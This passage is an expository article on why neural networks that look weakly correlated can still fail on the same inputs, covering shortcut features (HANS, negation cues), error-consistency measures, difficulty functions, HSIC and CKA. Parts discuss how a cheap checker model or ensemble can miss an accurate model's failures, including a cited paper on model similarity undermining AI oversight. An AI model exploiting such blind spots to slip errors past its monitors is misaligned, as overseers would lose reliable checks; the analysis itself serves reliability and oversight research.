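# Shared shortcuts and joint failure in neural networks that look weakly correlated

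## What it means for two models to fail together

A neural network is a program trained on examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its outputs match the answers in a training set. Organisations often run two or more networks on the same task, hoping that one will catch another's mistakes. Two networks fail together when both are wrong on the same input, and the more often this happens, the less protection the second network gives. Researchers often summarise how two networks relate with a single number, such as a correlation or a similarity score over a whole test set. That number can be low even when both networks rely on the same misleading feature of the input and fail on the same kind of case.

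One example comes from natural language inference, a standard text classification task. The classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) trained four classifiers, including ESIM and BERT, on MNLI, a collection of 392,702 such pairs. ESIM processes the words of a sentence in order. BERT is a transformer, the design behind current language models, and had learned from a large body of text before its training on MNLI. On MNLI's own test questions, ESIM got 77.3% right and BERT got 84.1%.

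McCoy and colleagues then wrote a second test set, HANS, from templates. One template yields pairs like "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers". Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise does not entail it. ESIM and BERT both scored 0.00 on the 1,000 pairs of this kind. That figure is rounded, so each may have got up to four right, which still leaves both wrong on at least 99% of the group. On the matching pairs where a passive premise really does entail the active hypothesis, both scored 1.00. They were answering "entailment" whenever the words overlapped. (Linguists got 97% of a sample of HANS right, so the sentences are not unreasonably hard.)

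These classifiers are small by 2026 standards, and the result does not automatically extend to today's large language models. It does hold for BERT. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT, after ordinary training, had accuracies of 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three HANS categories where overlap misleads. Accuracy on the first category varied widely between training runs.

### Shortcut, subpopulation, representation

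Word overlap is a *shortcut feature* here, meaning a property of the input that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training set where the overlap rule gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one, so a classifier that follows the rule on those pairs is right 89% of the time. The exceptions are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and a classifier could learn that pattern as a separate cue and keep the overlap rule.

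In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the position and was reduced to random guessing when position no longer matched shape. Nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the intended rule. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, and proposes one that compares features with one another.

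A *subpopulation* is a set of inputs that share a property, such as all pairs with a passive premise or all pairs containing a negation. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in a hypothesis are strong signs of the label "contradiction", apparently because crowd workers tend to use a negation when asked to write a contradicting sentence. The cue misleads when a pair contains such a word but its correct label is "entailment". In the MNLI training split that *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes, 1,521 of 206,175 examples (0.74%) are such pairs. If a test set has the same proportions, a model can get all of these pairs wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

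A *representation* is the set of numbers that a layer of a network produces for an input. A representation can contain information that the network does not use in its answer. Earlier work had shown that BERT does well at subject–verb agreement, which requires telling subject from object, yet BERT scored 0.00 on HANS pairs that merely swap the two. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. The retrained model may have partly memorised templates, since it sometimes failed on kinds of sentence missing from the added data. But an inability to represent word order is a poor explanation of the original failure.

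### A backup or a duplicate

A second model can be redundant in two opposing senses. It can be a backup, like a second pump that runs when the first one stops, or it can be superfluous, like a second adjective that adds nothing to a sentence.

Adding a second model can help on some inputs and not on others. On the passive pairs, BERT, ESIM and the other two classifiers in the study all scored 0.00, so using all four is no better than using one, even though one of them ignores word order and another works from a parse tree. HANS also has pairs built on conjunctions, such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with "The actor saw the doctor". ESIM scored 0.00 on those and BERT 0.39, so BERT correctly classifies roughly two fifths of the pairs that ESIM gets wrong. The models and the shortcut are the same in both groups, but the rate of *joint failure*, the share of inputs on which both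 models are wrong, is lower on the conjunction pairs.

Separate accuracy figures seldom reveal the joint failure rate. Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, never the premise, and it still labelled 67.0% of SNLI (an older collection of the same type) correctly, against 34.3% for always giving the most common label. They called the questions it missed "hard" and the rest "easy", then tested three full models on both. The models scored between 92.4% and 93.4% on the easy questions and between 69.4% and 72.7% on the hard ones. All three lost more than 20 points on the hard questions, but that doesn't show that they missed the same ones. Two of the models had error rates of 30.6% and 28.7% on the hard questions, so their joint failure rate there could be anywhere from zero to 28.7%. The passive pairs were a special case because two models with zero accuracy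 must both fail on every input. In other cases, measuring joint failure requires a record of each model's right and wrong answers for each input.

### The two-by-two table

Four counts summarize such a record. In the invented example below, two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 90% right.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 819 | 81 | 900 |
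| **A wrong** | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The models agree, meaning both are right or both are wrong, on 838 questions, or 83.8%. Raw agreement mostly reflects how accurate the models are. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would both be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Two independent models with 50% accuracy would agree on 50%. Here agreement is only 1.8 percentage points above the chance level, but the models fail together on 19 questions, nearly twice the 10 expected if they were independent.

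Three measures correct for chance. Write $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the two error rates and $j$ for the joint failure rate.

| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | $1 - e_A - e_B + 2j$ | 0.838 |
| Joint failure rate | $j$ | 0.019 |
| Lift | $\dfrac{j}{e_A e_B}$ | 1.9 |
| Error correlation | $\dfrac{j - e_A e_B}{\sqrt{e_A(1-e_A)\,e_B(1-e_B)}}$ | 0.10 |
| Error consistency | $\dfrac{2(j - e_A e_B)}{e_A(1-e_B) + e_B(1-e_A)}$ | 0.10 |

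*Lift* is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if the models failed independently. *Error correlation* is the Pearson correlation between the two models' errors, coded as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Statisticians also call it phi. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, define the correlation of classification errors using the same coding, but use a different coefficient, $\phi_K$, in their experiments because, they argue, Pearson's misses nonlinear relations. That concern doesn't apply to two binary variables, for which zero correlation already means independence. Because they use $\phi_K$, their published values are not comparable with phi.

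*Error consistency* comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*. They take the observed agreement $c_{obs}$, subtract the agreement $c_{exp}$ that independent models of the same accuracies would reach, and divide by the most that could remain:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}} = \frac{0.838 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.10$$

This is Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between human raters, with "right" and "wrong" as the two ratings. It equals the longer formula in the table, but this form makes it easier to see that error correlation and error consistency both scale the excess of joint failures over chance, $j - e_A e_B$, and differ only in how they scale it. The two measures are equal when the models have equal error rates, and otherwise error consistency is closer to zero.

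Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that for equally accurate models kappa can be read as the share of copied responses. For example, kappa would be 0.10 if B copied A's result, right or wrong, on a tenth of the questions and answered independently on the rest. This interpretation fails when the models' accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high kappa can be. Suppose A is wrong on 100 questions in 1,000 and B on 400, including all 100 of A's. B is never right when A is wrong, yet error consistency is only 0.29 and error correlation 0.41. If B is meant to be a backup for A, it also matters what share of A's failures B repeats, which is 100% in this example and 19% in the table above.

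Small samples also make kappa imprecise. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 test items, so a kappa of 0.10 from a few hundred questions is hard to tell from zero. Larger values are easier to distinguish from zero. Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen image classifiers, using as few as 160 pictures in some tests. They found the highest consistency, 0.793, between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which come from different design families and have 121 and 18 layers. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other. Geirhos and colleagues inferred that a group of such networks may protect against errors less than its size suggests, since ensembles benefit from independent errors.

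None of the five measures in the table shows whether the two models gave the *same* wrong answer. A joint failure in which they did is a *same-answer error*, and counting these requires the models' individual answers. With only two possible labels, as in HANS, every joint failure is a same-answer error. With MNLI's three labels, each input has two wrong answers, and models that chose between them at random would match on about half of their joint failures. The distinction matters to anyone who uses disagreement as an alarm, because a joint failure sets it off only if the wrong answers differ. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) criticise error consistency for ignoring this distinction, and say that two models which are always wrong in different ways get a perfect score of 1. The formula actually gives zero divided by zero in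 that case, but the objection holds for any pair of models that fail on the same inputs with different wrong answers.

### Similar answers and similar insides

All these measures concern *functional similarity*, how alike two networks' outputs are on the same inputs. *Representational similarity* is how alike their representations of those inputs are, and centred kernel alignment (CKA) is one score for it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, concludes that the two kinds of measure cannot in general be expected to correlate. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks can also produce the same outputs from different representations, much as two sorting algorithms return the same list by different steps.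 High functional similarity on one test set may only mean that the inputs were easy. A high representational score may arise because the score ignores some differences. Many scores, for example, treat two representations as identical when one is a rotation of the other.

Geirhos and colleagues make a stronger claim for error consistency, that a value of zero implies two systems are not using the same strategy. This is reasonable if the strategy determines the answers across the whole test set. But a shortcut may determine the answer on only one input in a hundred and leave the rest to other features, on which the two models differ. The table above shows nine more joint failures than chance would give. The error correlation is 0.10 whether these are nine unrelated questions or nine prompts of one kind that both models get wrong for the same reason. This leaves open when a low overall score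 fails to rule out shared failure, and when a high one predicts it.

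## How weak correlation can hide shared failures

Suppose that 1% of a task's inputs contain a cue that misleads two models, such as a negation that both treat as a sign of "contradiction". Each model fails on 90% of those inputs and on 5% of the rest. Within each group of inputs, the two models fail independently. A million inputs would then divide as follows.

| | Inputs | Failures of each model | Joint failures |
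|---|---|---|---|
| With the misleading cue | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Without it | 990,000 | 49,500 | 2,475 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 58,500 | 10,575 |

Each model fails on 5.85% of inputs, and both fail on 1.06%. If their failures were independent overall, the joint rate would be 0.34%, so the lift is 3.1. The error correlation is only 0.13, yet 77% of the joint failures occur in the 1% of inputs that contain the cue. The second model is a decent backup except on those inputs, and the correlation alone doesn't reveal that exception.

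The correlation is low partly because the group is rare, but also because the two models make many unrelated errors on the other 99% of inputs. If they made no mistakes there, the correlation would be 0.90. The next table varies the error rate on those inputs and keeps the group unchanged.

| Error rate without the cue | Error correlation | Lift | Share of joint failures that have the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
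| 0% | 0.90 | 100 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.42 | 23 | 99% |
| 5% | 0.13 | 3.1 | 77% |
| 20% | 0.03 | 1.1 | 17% |

Both models fail on the same number of negation inputs in every row, but the correlation makes this shared fault look serious on an easy test set and negligible on a hard one. Correlations from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare. Lift also falls on harder test sets, so using it instead doesn't solve this problem.

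Splitting the test set by group exposes the shared failure, because the joint failure rate is 81% with the cue and 0.25% without it. Recomputing the correlation within each group doesn't expose it. The example makes failures independent within each group, so the correlation is zero and the lift is 1.

### The difficulty function

The mathematics of this effect comes from work on flight-control software in the 1980s. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that programs generally would not fail independently, even if the teams never communicated. Their argument uses nothing specific to software.

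One training procedure can produce a population of different networks, depending on the random starting point and the order of the data. For an input $x$, the *difficulty function* $\theta(x)$ is the probability that a network drawn from this population fails on $x$. Eckhardt and Lee call it the intensity of coincident errors, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) uses the name "difficulty function". A single network fails on a randomly drawn input $X$ with probability $p = E[\theta(X)]$, the average difficulty.

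Now draw two networks independently. On a particular input $x$ they both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives the joint failure rate $j$:

$$j = E[\theta(X)^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

The second step uses the definition of variance. Since a variance is never negative, two independently drawn networks fail together at least as often as the independence formula $p^2$ predicts. The two rates are equal only if difficulty is the same for every input, apart from a set of inputs with probability zero. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

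In the negation example, difficulty is 0.9 on 1% of inputs and 0.05 on the rest, so $p = 0.0585$ and $p^2 = 0.0034$. The variance of a quantity with two values is the product of their shares times the squared gap between them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta(X)) = 0.01 \times 0.99 \times (0.9 - 0.05)^2 = 0.0072$$

The two terms add up to 0.0106, the joint failure rate in the first table. Dividing the variance by $p(1-p) = 0.055$ gives the error correlation, 0.13. About two thirds of joint failures are beyond what chance would produce, and all of that excess comes from the difference in difficulty between the two groups.

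Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, explains the result with two emergency cooling pumps of the same type. If one fails to start, conditions are probably hard on all such pumps, so the other is more likely to fail too. If each pump fails with probability $p$, the chance that both fail lies between $p^2$ and $p$, and at $p$ the second pump adds no protection. The same reasoning applies to the two networks. An input has a 1% chance of containing the misleading cue. If one network fails on it, that chance rises to 15%, and the other network's chance of failing rises from 5.85% to 18%. If both fail, the chance that the input contains the cue is 77%.

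Small differences in difficulty between inputs matter when people combine many models to reach very low failure rates. Eckhardt and Lee invented a population of programs in which about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five of these programs fails about a hundred times less often than a single program, while the independence formula predicts an improvement of more than a hundred thousand times. Getting below one failure in a billion would take seventeen programs, but the formula predicts five.

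Majority voting makes performance worse on inputs whose difficulty exceeds one half. In the negation example, a single network fails on 90% of the inputs with the cue, while a vote among three networks fails on 97% of them. As more networks are added, the overall failure rate falls from 5.85% towards a limit of 1%, because the vote becomes wrong on practically every input with the cue and right on practically all the others.

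*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that ran 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. The excess is consistent with a difficulty function that varies across inputs, although the count alone doesn't show what made those inputs difficult.

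The identity describes an average over pairs of networks, so a particular pair may do much better or worse. Two networks from the same population could fail on entirely different inputs by luck. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to a fair coin that lands heads twice in two tosses.

For a particular pair, Littlewood and colleagues give a related formula that needs no population. Divide the inputs into groups, and the excess of joint failures over chance splits into two parts:

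- a between-group part, which is positive if the groups where one model fails often tend to be those where the other does too;
- a within-group part, which is the dependence left over inside each group, averaged across groups.

In the negation example, the within-group part is zero. Littlewood and colleagues expect both parts to be positive, on average, for programs developed by the same method, because both developers tend to have similar problems with inputs of the same type. So even if a tester finds that two models fail independently within every known category of input, the models may not fail independently overall.

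The other limit is that the identity does not distinguish between causes of difficulty. An input may be difficult because its wording is ambiguous or because it contains a cue that misleads only this population of networks. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, prove that if each model may have its own failure probability on each input, any joint pattern of right and wrong answers, among any number of models, is a mixture of patterns in which the models are independent. Some explanation based on difficulty will therefore always fit, so a good fit is not evidence that the models lack a common shortcut. This is a problem for the item response models that researchers use to estimate question difficulty.

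### Two kinds of model

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both models come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. If model A comes from one development method and model B from another, each method has its own difficulty function, and the joint failure rate becomes

$$j = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

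The covariance equals the variance in the earlier formula when the two functions are the same, and it can be smaller when they differ. It can even be negative if what is hard for one method is easy for the other, in which case the two models fail together less often than independent models would.

Suppose model B is trained in a way that removes the negation shortcut but leaves it with a different one, which misleads it on 90% of a separate 1% of inputs. Both models still fail 5.85% of the time, but their joint failure rate drops from 1.06% to 0.335%, slightly below the 0.342% for independent models. The error correlation drops from 0.13 to −0.001, so a roughly threefold reduction in joint failures changes the correlation by only about 0.13. Even if two models with these error rates never failed together, their correlation would only be −0.06, so the correlations for good and poor backups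 mostly fall in a narrow range around zero.

Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They also warn that diversity can do more harm than good. If method B is much less reliable than A, a B model may still fail on A's difficult inputs so often that a second A model would be the better choice. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies Littlewood and colleagues' model to neural networks, treating design choices as the development methods.

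The covariance is a sum over all inputs, so negative terms can cancel positive ones. In the invented example below, failures are again independent within each group.

| Group | Share of inputs | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue that misleads both | 1% | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Hard for A only | 27% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Hard for B only | 27% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Easy for both | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

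Each model fails on 9% of inputs, and both fail on 0.81%, which is exactly 0.09 × 0.09, so the error correlation is 0 and the lift is 1. But every joint failure comes from the 1% of inputs with the misleading cue. So no measure computed from the two-by-two table of right and wrong answers can distinguish this pair from two models with no shared shortcut. The exact cancellation is contrived, but partial cancellation requires only that each model also has weaknesses of its own, which most models do.

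### When one model fails far more often

People often use a small, cheap model to check a larger and more accurate one. Say the accurate model A fails on 1% of inputs, the checker B fails on 20%, and all of A's failures lie inside B's. The checker is useless, since it is wrong every time A is wrong. The error correlation is

$$\frac{0.01 - 0.01 \times 0.20}{\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99 \times 0.20 \times 0.80}} = 0.20$$

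No pair with these error rates can have a higher one. The joint failure rate can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, and this pair has already reached that limit. For error rates $e_A \le e_B$, the ceiling is

$$\phi_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{e_A(1-e_B)}{e_B(1-e_A)}}$$

It equals 1 only when the error rates are equal. Error consistency is even lower in this case, at 0.08. Lift also has a maximum, $1/e_B$, which is 5 here.

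A correlation of 0.20 thus means different things for different pairs. For two models that each fail on 5% of inputs, it means that B repeats 24% of A's failures. For the accurate model and its checker it means 100%. Dividing the correlation by its ceiling corrects for this when the correlation is positive, and the result has a simple form:

$$\frac{\phi}{\phi_{max}} = \frac{P(\text{B fails} \mid \text{A fails}) - e_B}{1 - e_B}$$

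This is 1 for the useless checker and 0.20 for the pair with equal error rates.

### Scores that hide what failures show

Networks usually produce a continuous score before an answer, and researchers sometimes correlate the scores instead of the failures. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two variables. *Brownian distance covariance* (2010) points out that zero correlation is equivalent to independence when the variables are jointly normal (they follow a two-dimensional bell curve). In other cases, variables with zero correlation may still be dependent.

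Let $Z$ be the length of a sentence in standard units, so that 0 is average, positive values are long and negative values are short. Assume that $Z$ follows a standard normal distribution. Model 1 has the score $Z$, which rises with length. Model 2 has the score $Z^2 - 1$, which is high for very long and very short sentences alike. The covariance of the two scores is

$$E[Z(Z^2-1)] = E[Z^3] - E[Z] = 0$$

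because the normal distribution is symmetric. Among long sentences the scores rise together, among short ones they move in opposite directions, and the two trends cancel. Knowing model 1's score nevertheless fixes model 2's completely.

Suppose model 1 fails when $Z$ exceeds 2 and model 2 fails when $|Z|$ exceeds 2. Model 1 fails on 2.3% of sentences and model 2 on 4.6%. Model 2 fails on every sentence that model 1 does, so the lift is 22 and the error correlation is 0.70, the highest possible for those error rates. Researchers could correctly report a correlation of either zero or 0.70 for this pair, depending on which quantities they correlate.

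### Measures of dependence beyond correlation

Statisticians have several measures that detect nonlinear dependence. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning the other. For variables $U$ and $V$ with a finite number of values,

$$I(U;V) = \sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Mutual information is zero exactly when $U$ and $V$ are independent, so it detects dependence of any form. For two failure indicators, the fraction inside the logarithm is the lift in the "both fail" cell. Mutual information averages the logarithms of this and the corresponding ratios in the other three cells, weighted by each cell's probability. In the negation example it is 0.008 bits, compared with 0.32 bits of uncertainty about whether a single model fails, so it is also subject to dilution. It is also hard to estimate for the activations of a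 network layer, which may have thousands of dimensions.

*Distance correlation*, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov proposed in *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008), avoids estimating probabilities. It asks whether inputs that are far apart according to one variable are also far apart according to the other. The calculation, in the form that *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) summarises, goes as follows:

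1. For each variable, compute the distance between every pair of inputs and put the distances in a matrix.
2. Centre each matrix so that every row and column sums to zero.
3. Multiply the two matrices entry by entry and average the products. This average is the squared distance covariance.
4. Divide by the corresponding quantity for each variable with itself, as with an ordinary correlation, and take the square root.

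Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1. If both variables have finite means, it is zero only when they are independent. For example, if one score is −1, 0 and 1 on three equally likely inputs and the other is its square (1, 0 and 1), their Pearson correlation is 0 but their distance correlation is 0.56. The two variables can also have different numbers of dimensions, which helps when comparing layers of different widths.

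The *Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) generalises this idea by replacing distance with a similarity function called a kernel. If $k$ measures similarity between values of $U$ and $l$ between values of $V$, then

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(U,V) = E\big[\tilde{k}(U,U')\,\tilde{l}(V,V')\big]$$

where $(U',V')$ is a second, independent draw of the pair and the tilde marks centring, as in step 2. HSIC is also a squared distance between two probability distributions: the actual joint distribution of $U$ and $V$, and the one they would have if they were independent. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) proves that distance covariance is HSIC with a particular choice of kernel.

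The kernel determines which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. With a Gaussian kernel, where similarity decays smoothly with distance, HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. With a linear kernel, which is the plain product of two values, HSIC detects only linear dependence and would be zero for the sentence-length scores. The kernel affects CKA in the same way, because CKA is HSIC normalised to lie between 0 and 1.

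### Why the pair of failure indicators hides nothing nonlinear

None of these measures can find dependence between two failure indicators that the ordinary correlation misses. Let A fail with probability $a$, B with probability $b$, and both with probability $j$. Zero correlation means $j = ab$. The other three cells of the table follow by subtraction:

- only A fails: $a - ab = a(1-b)$
- only B fails: $b - ab = (1-a)b$
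- neither fails: $1 - a - b + ab = (1-a)(1-b)$

Every cell is the product of its two marginal probabilities, so the two indicators are independent. An indicator has only two values, and any function on two points is a straight line, so the relation between them can't be nonlinear.

The more elaborate measures reduce to the error correlation when both variables are binary. Distance correlation equals its absolute value, and normalised HSIC equals its square for any kernel that distinguishes correct from incorrect answers. In the negation example, distance correlation is 0.13 and normalised HSIC is 0.017. The error correlation captures any dependence between the records of which inputs two models get wrong, but it can miss nonlinear dependence between their scores or activations.

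The proof covers only two indicators at a time. With three models, the failures can be independent in every pair but not across all three. In the standard example, models A and B each fail half the time, independently, and model C fails whenever exactly one of them does, which makes its failures the "exclusive or" (XOR) of theirs. C also fails half the time, and its failures are independent of A's and of B's, considered separately. But the results of any two models determine the result of the third.

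In this version the three models never fail together, whereas fully independent models would do so one time in eight. If C instead fails whenever A and B are both right or both wrong, every pair is still independent, but all three fail together one time in four.

The same effect occurs at error rates more realistic than 50%. Suppose three models each fail on 10% of inputs. All three fail together on 1%, each fails alone on another 9%, and no input causes exactly two to fail. Any two models fail together on 1% of inputs, the same rate as if they were independent. All pairwise correlations are therefore zero, even though the third model fails whenever the other two do.

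This can hurt or help, depending on how the system combines the models' answers. A system that needs only one correct model fails on 1% of inputs, ten times the 0.1% expected under full independence. A majority vote also fails on 1%, but independence would give 2.8%. The vote does better here because exactly two of the three models never fail on the same input.

A matrix of pairwise correlations, the usual summary for a set of models, would show zeros in all these cases. Eckhardt and Lee criticised an earlier reliability model on similar grounds, because it calculated the probability of several simultaneous failures from pairwise probabilities. Some measures cover larger sets. For example, *Quantifying Dependence Between Random Vectors* (2026) mentions an extension of distance covariance from pairs to any number of variables.

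The pair of models with the cancelling covariance has the same structure as the XOR example. A's failures and B's failures are independent of each other unless the calculation includes a third variable, which is whether the input contains the misleading cue.

### Why HSIC does not rescue a rare group

Since HSIC with a suitable kernel detects every form of dependence, one might hope that it would pick up a shared response to a rare cue in the networks' representations. In principle it does, with unlimited data, but its value is tiny. A formula from Lopez, Milhaud and Vandekerkhove (2026), in *Testing independence in contamination models*, shows why. Their subject is a population made up of a majority and a contaminating group with share $\varepsilon$. Let $D$ be the difference between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have under independence. Then

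$$D = (1-\varepsilon)K_0 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta + \varepsilon K$$

Here $K_0$ is the same difference computed within the majority, and $K$ is the difference within the group. The term $\Delta$ is the product of two gaps, one for each variable, between the variable's distributions in the group and in the majority. In the negation example, $K_0$ and $K$ are zero and $\Delta$ is $0.85^2$ for the "both fail" cell. This makes $D$ equal to 0.0072, the same as the variance from Eckhardt and Lee's identity.

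If the two variables are independent in the majority, $K_0$ is zero and both remaining terms are proportional to $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. HSIC is a squared distance, so it is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. For example, if two networks' representations are identical on 1% of inputs and unrelated on the rest, and each network's activations have the same distribution on that 1% as elsewhere, normalised HSIC is 0.0001.

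Real networks' representations are usually related on the majority of inputs, so $K_0$ usually dominates and the score mostly reflects how similar the networks are on ordinary inputs. When the activations have the same distribution in both groups, changing the dependence inside a 1% group changes HSIC by at most a few percent of its largest possible value. Two networks can therefore have a high score and behave differently on the rare group, or have a low score and behave identically there.

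The choice of kernel can reduce this dilution. A Gaussian kernel has a maximum value, so no single input can contribute much. The plain product has no maximum, so a 1% group with activations about ten times as large as usual would account for around half the variance. HSIC would then detect the group, but only because its activations are extreme. A shared shortcut that produces activations of ordinary size would stay diluted.

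Small correlations are also hard to tell from zero in a finite test set. *Detection of Sparse Positive Dependence* (Arias-Castro, Huang and Verzelen, 2018) studies two normally distributed scores that are independent on most inputs and positively correlated on the remaining fraction $\varepsilon$. It proves that if $\varepsilon$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of inputs $n$ grows, a test based on covariance loses all its power. With 10,000 inputs, that threshold is about 1%. Even if the scores agree perfectly on 1% of the inputs, the expected correlation across the whole test set is no larger than one standard deviation of the sampling noise.

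Their alternative takes the difference between the two scores on each input and checks whether more differences are near zero than chance would give. It works on much rarer groups, as long as the scores inside the group agree closely enough, but it requires knowing how the scores are distributed. A version based on ranks drops that requirement, but Arias-Castro and colleagues know of no rank test with any power once $\varepsilon$ falls below about $n^{-3/4}$, or ten inputs in 10,000. These results are for very large samples, so the numbers are only rough guides.

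Failure indicators make detection easier than this, because the rare group also has a higher failure rate. With 10,000 test inputs, the correlation of 0.13 in the negation example is about thirteen standard errors from zero, so any significance test would detect it. But a correlation of 0.13 looks harmless, and it doesn't identify negation as the cause. A tester who already suspects negation can count joint failures among the roughly 100 test inputs with the cue. Both models would fail on about 81 of them.

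## What centred kernel alignment measures and misses

Researchers can compare two networks' representations on any set of inputs, without labels or a suspicion about what makes the networks fail. Counting joint failures on inputs with a negation requires both labels and a suspicion that negation is the problem. A popular score for comparing representations is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed for neural networks.

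### How the score is built

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures how similar a layer's responses to different inputs are within each network, then compares the two patterns of similarity. This avoids matching individual neurons, since a neuron in one network usually has no counterpart in the other, and the two layers may have different widths.

1. Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and record one layer's activations from each. This gives a matrix $X$ with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and a matrix $Y$ for the second network.
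2. Subtract each column's mean, so that every neuron's average activation is zero.
3. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in $X$. The results form an $n \times n$ matrix $K = XX^T$, in which an entry is large if the network gives those two inputs similar activations. Do the same for the second network to get $L = YY^T$.
4. Multiply $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and add up the products. Apart from a constant factor, this sum is HSIC with a linear kernel.
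5. Divide by the geometric mean of the values that each network gets when compared with itself.

The result is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}} = \frac{\lVert Y^T X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^T X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^T Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The right-hand form applies only to the linear version. Its numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, again apart from a constant. The score is 0 if all those covariances are zero, and 1 if $K$ and $L$ are proportional. If each layer has a single neuron, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, so a correlation of 0.3 becomes a CKA of 0.09.

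The kernel version replaces the dot product in step 3 with another kernel and centres the resulting matrices. The usual choice is the Gaussian or RBF kernel,

$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

With a small bandwidth $\sigma$, only close neighbours count as similar. Kornblith and colleagues set $\sigma$ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs and found that this version agreed with the linear one in most of their experiments. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that results at a bandwidth of 0.4 followed the linear ones closely, and uses 0.2 to measure local structure. Below, "CKA" means the linear version.

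### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating or reflecting a representation, reordering its neurons, or multiplying all its activations by the same constant leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching a single direction changes it, so CKA is not invariant to all invertible linear maps.

Centred kernel alignment can change when a representation $X$ is multiplied by an invertible matrix $A$, even if the network's outputs stay the same. The next layer multiplies $X$ by a weight matrix $W$, so replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves every output unchanged. A score that tracked only function would therefore ignore $A$. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that a score which ignores $A$ can't distinguish between representations whose rank equals the number of inputs, which is a problem for wide layers. They also argue that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random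 starting points develop similar high-variance directions.

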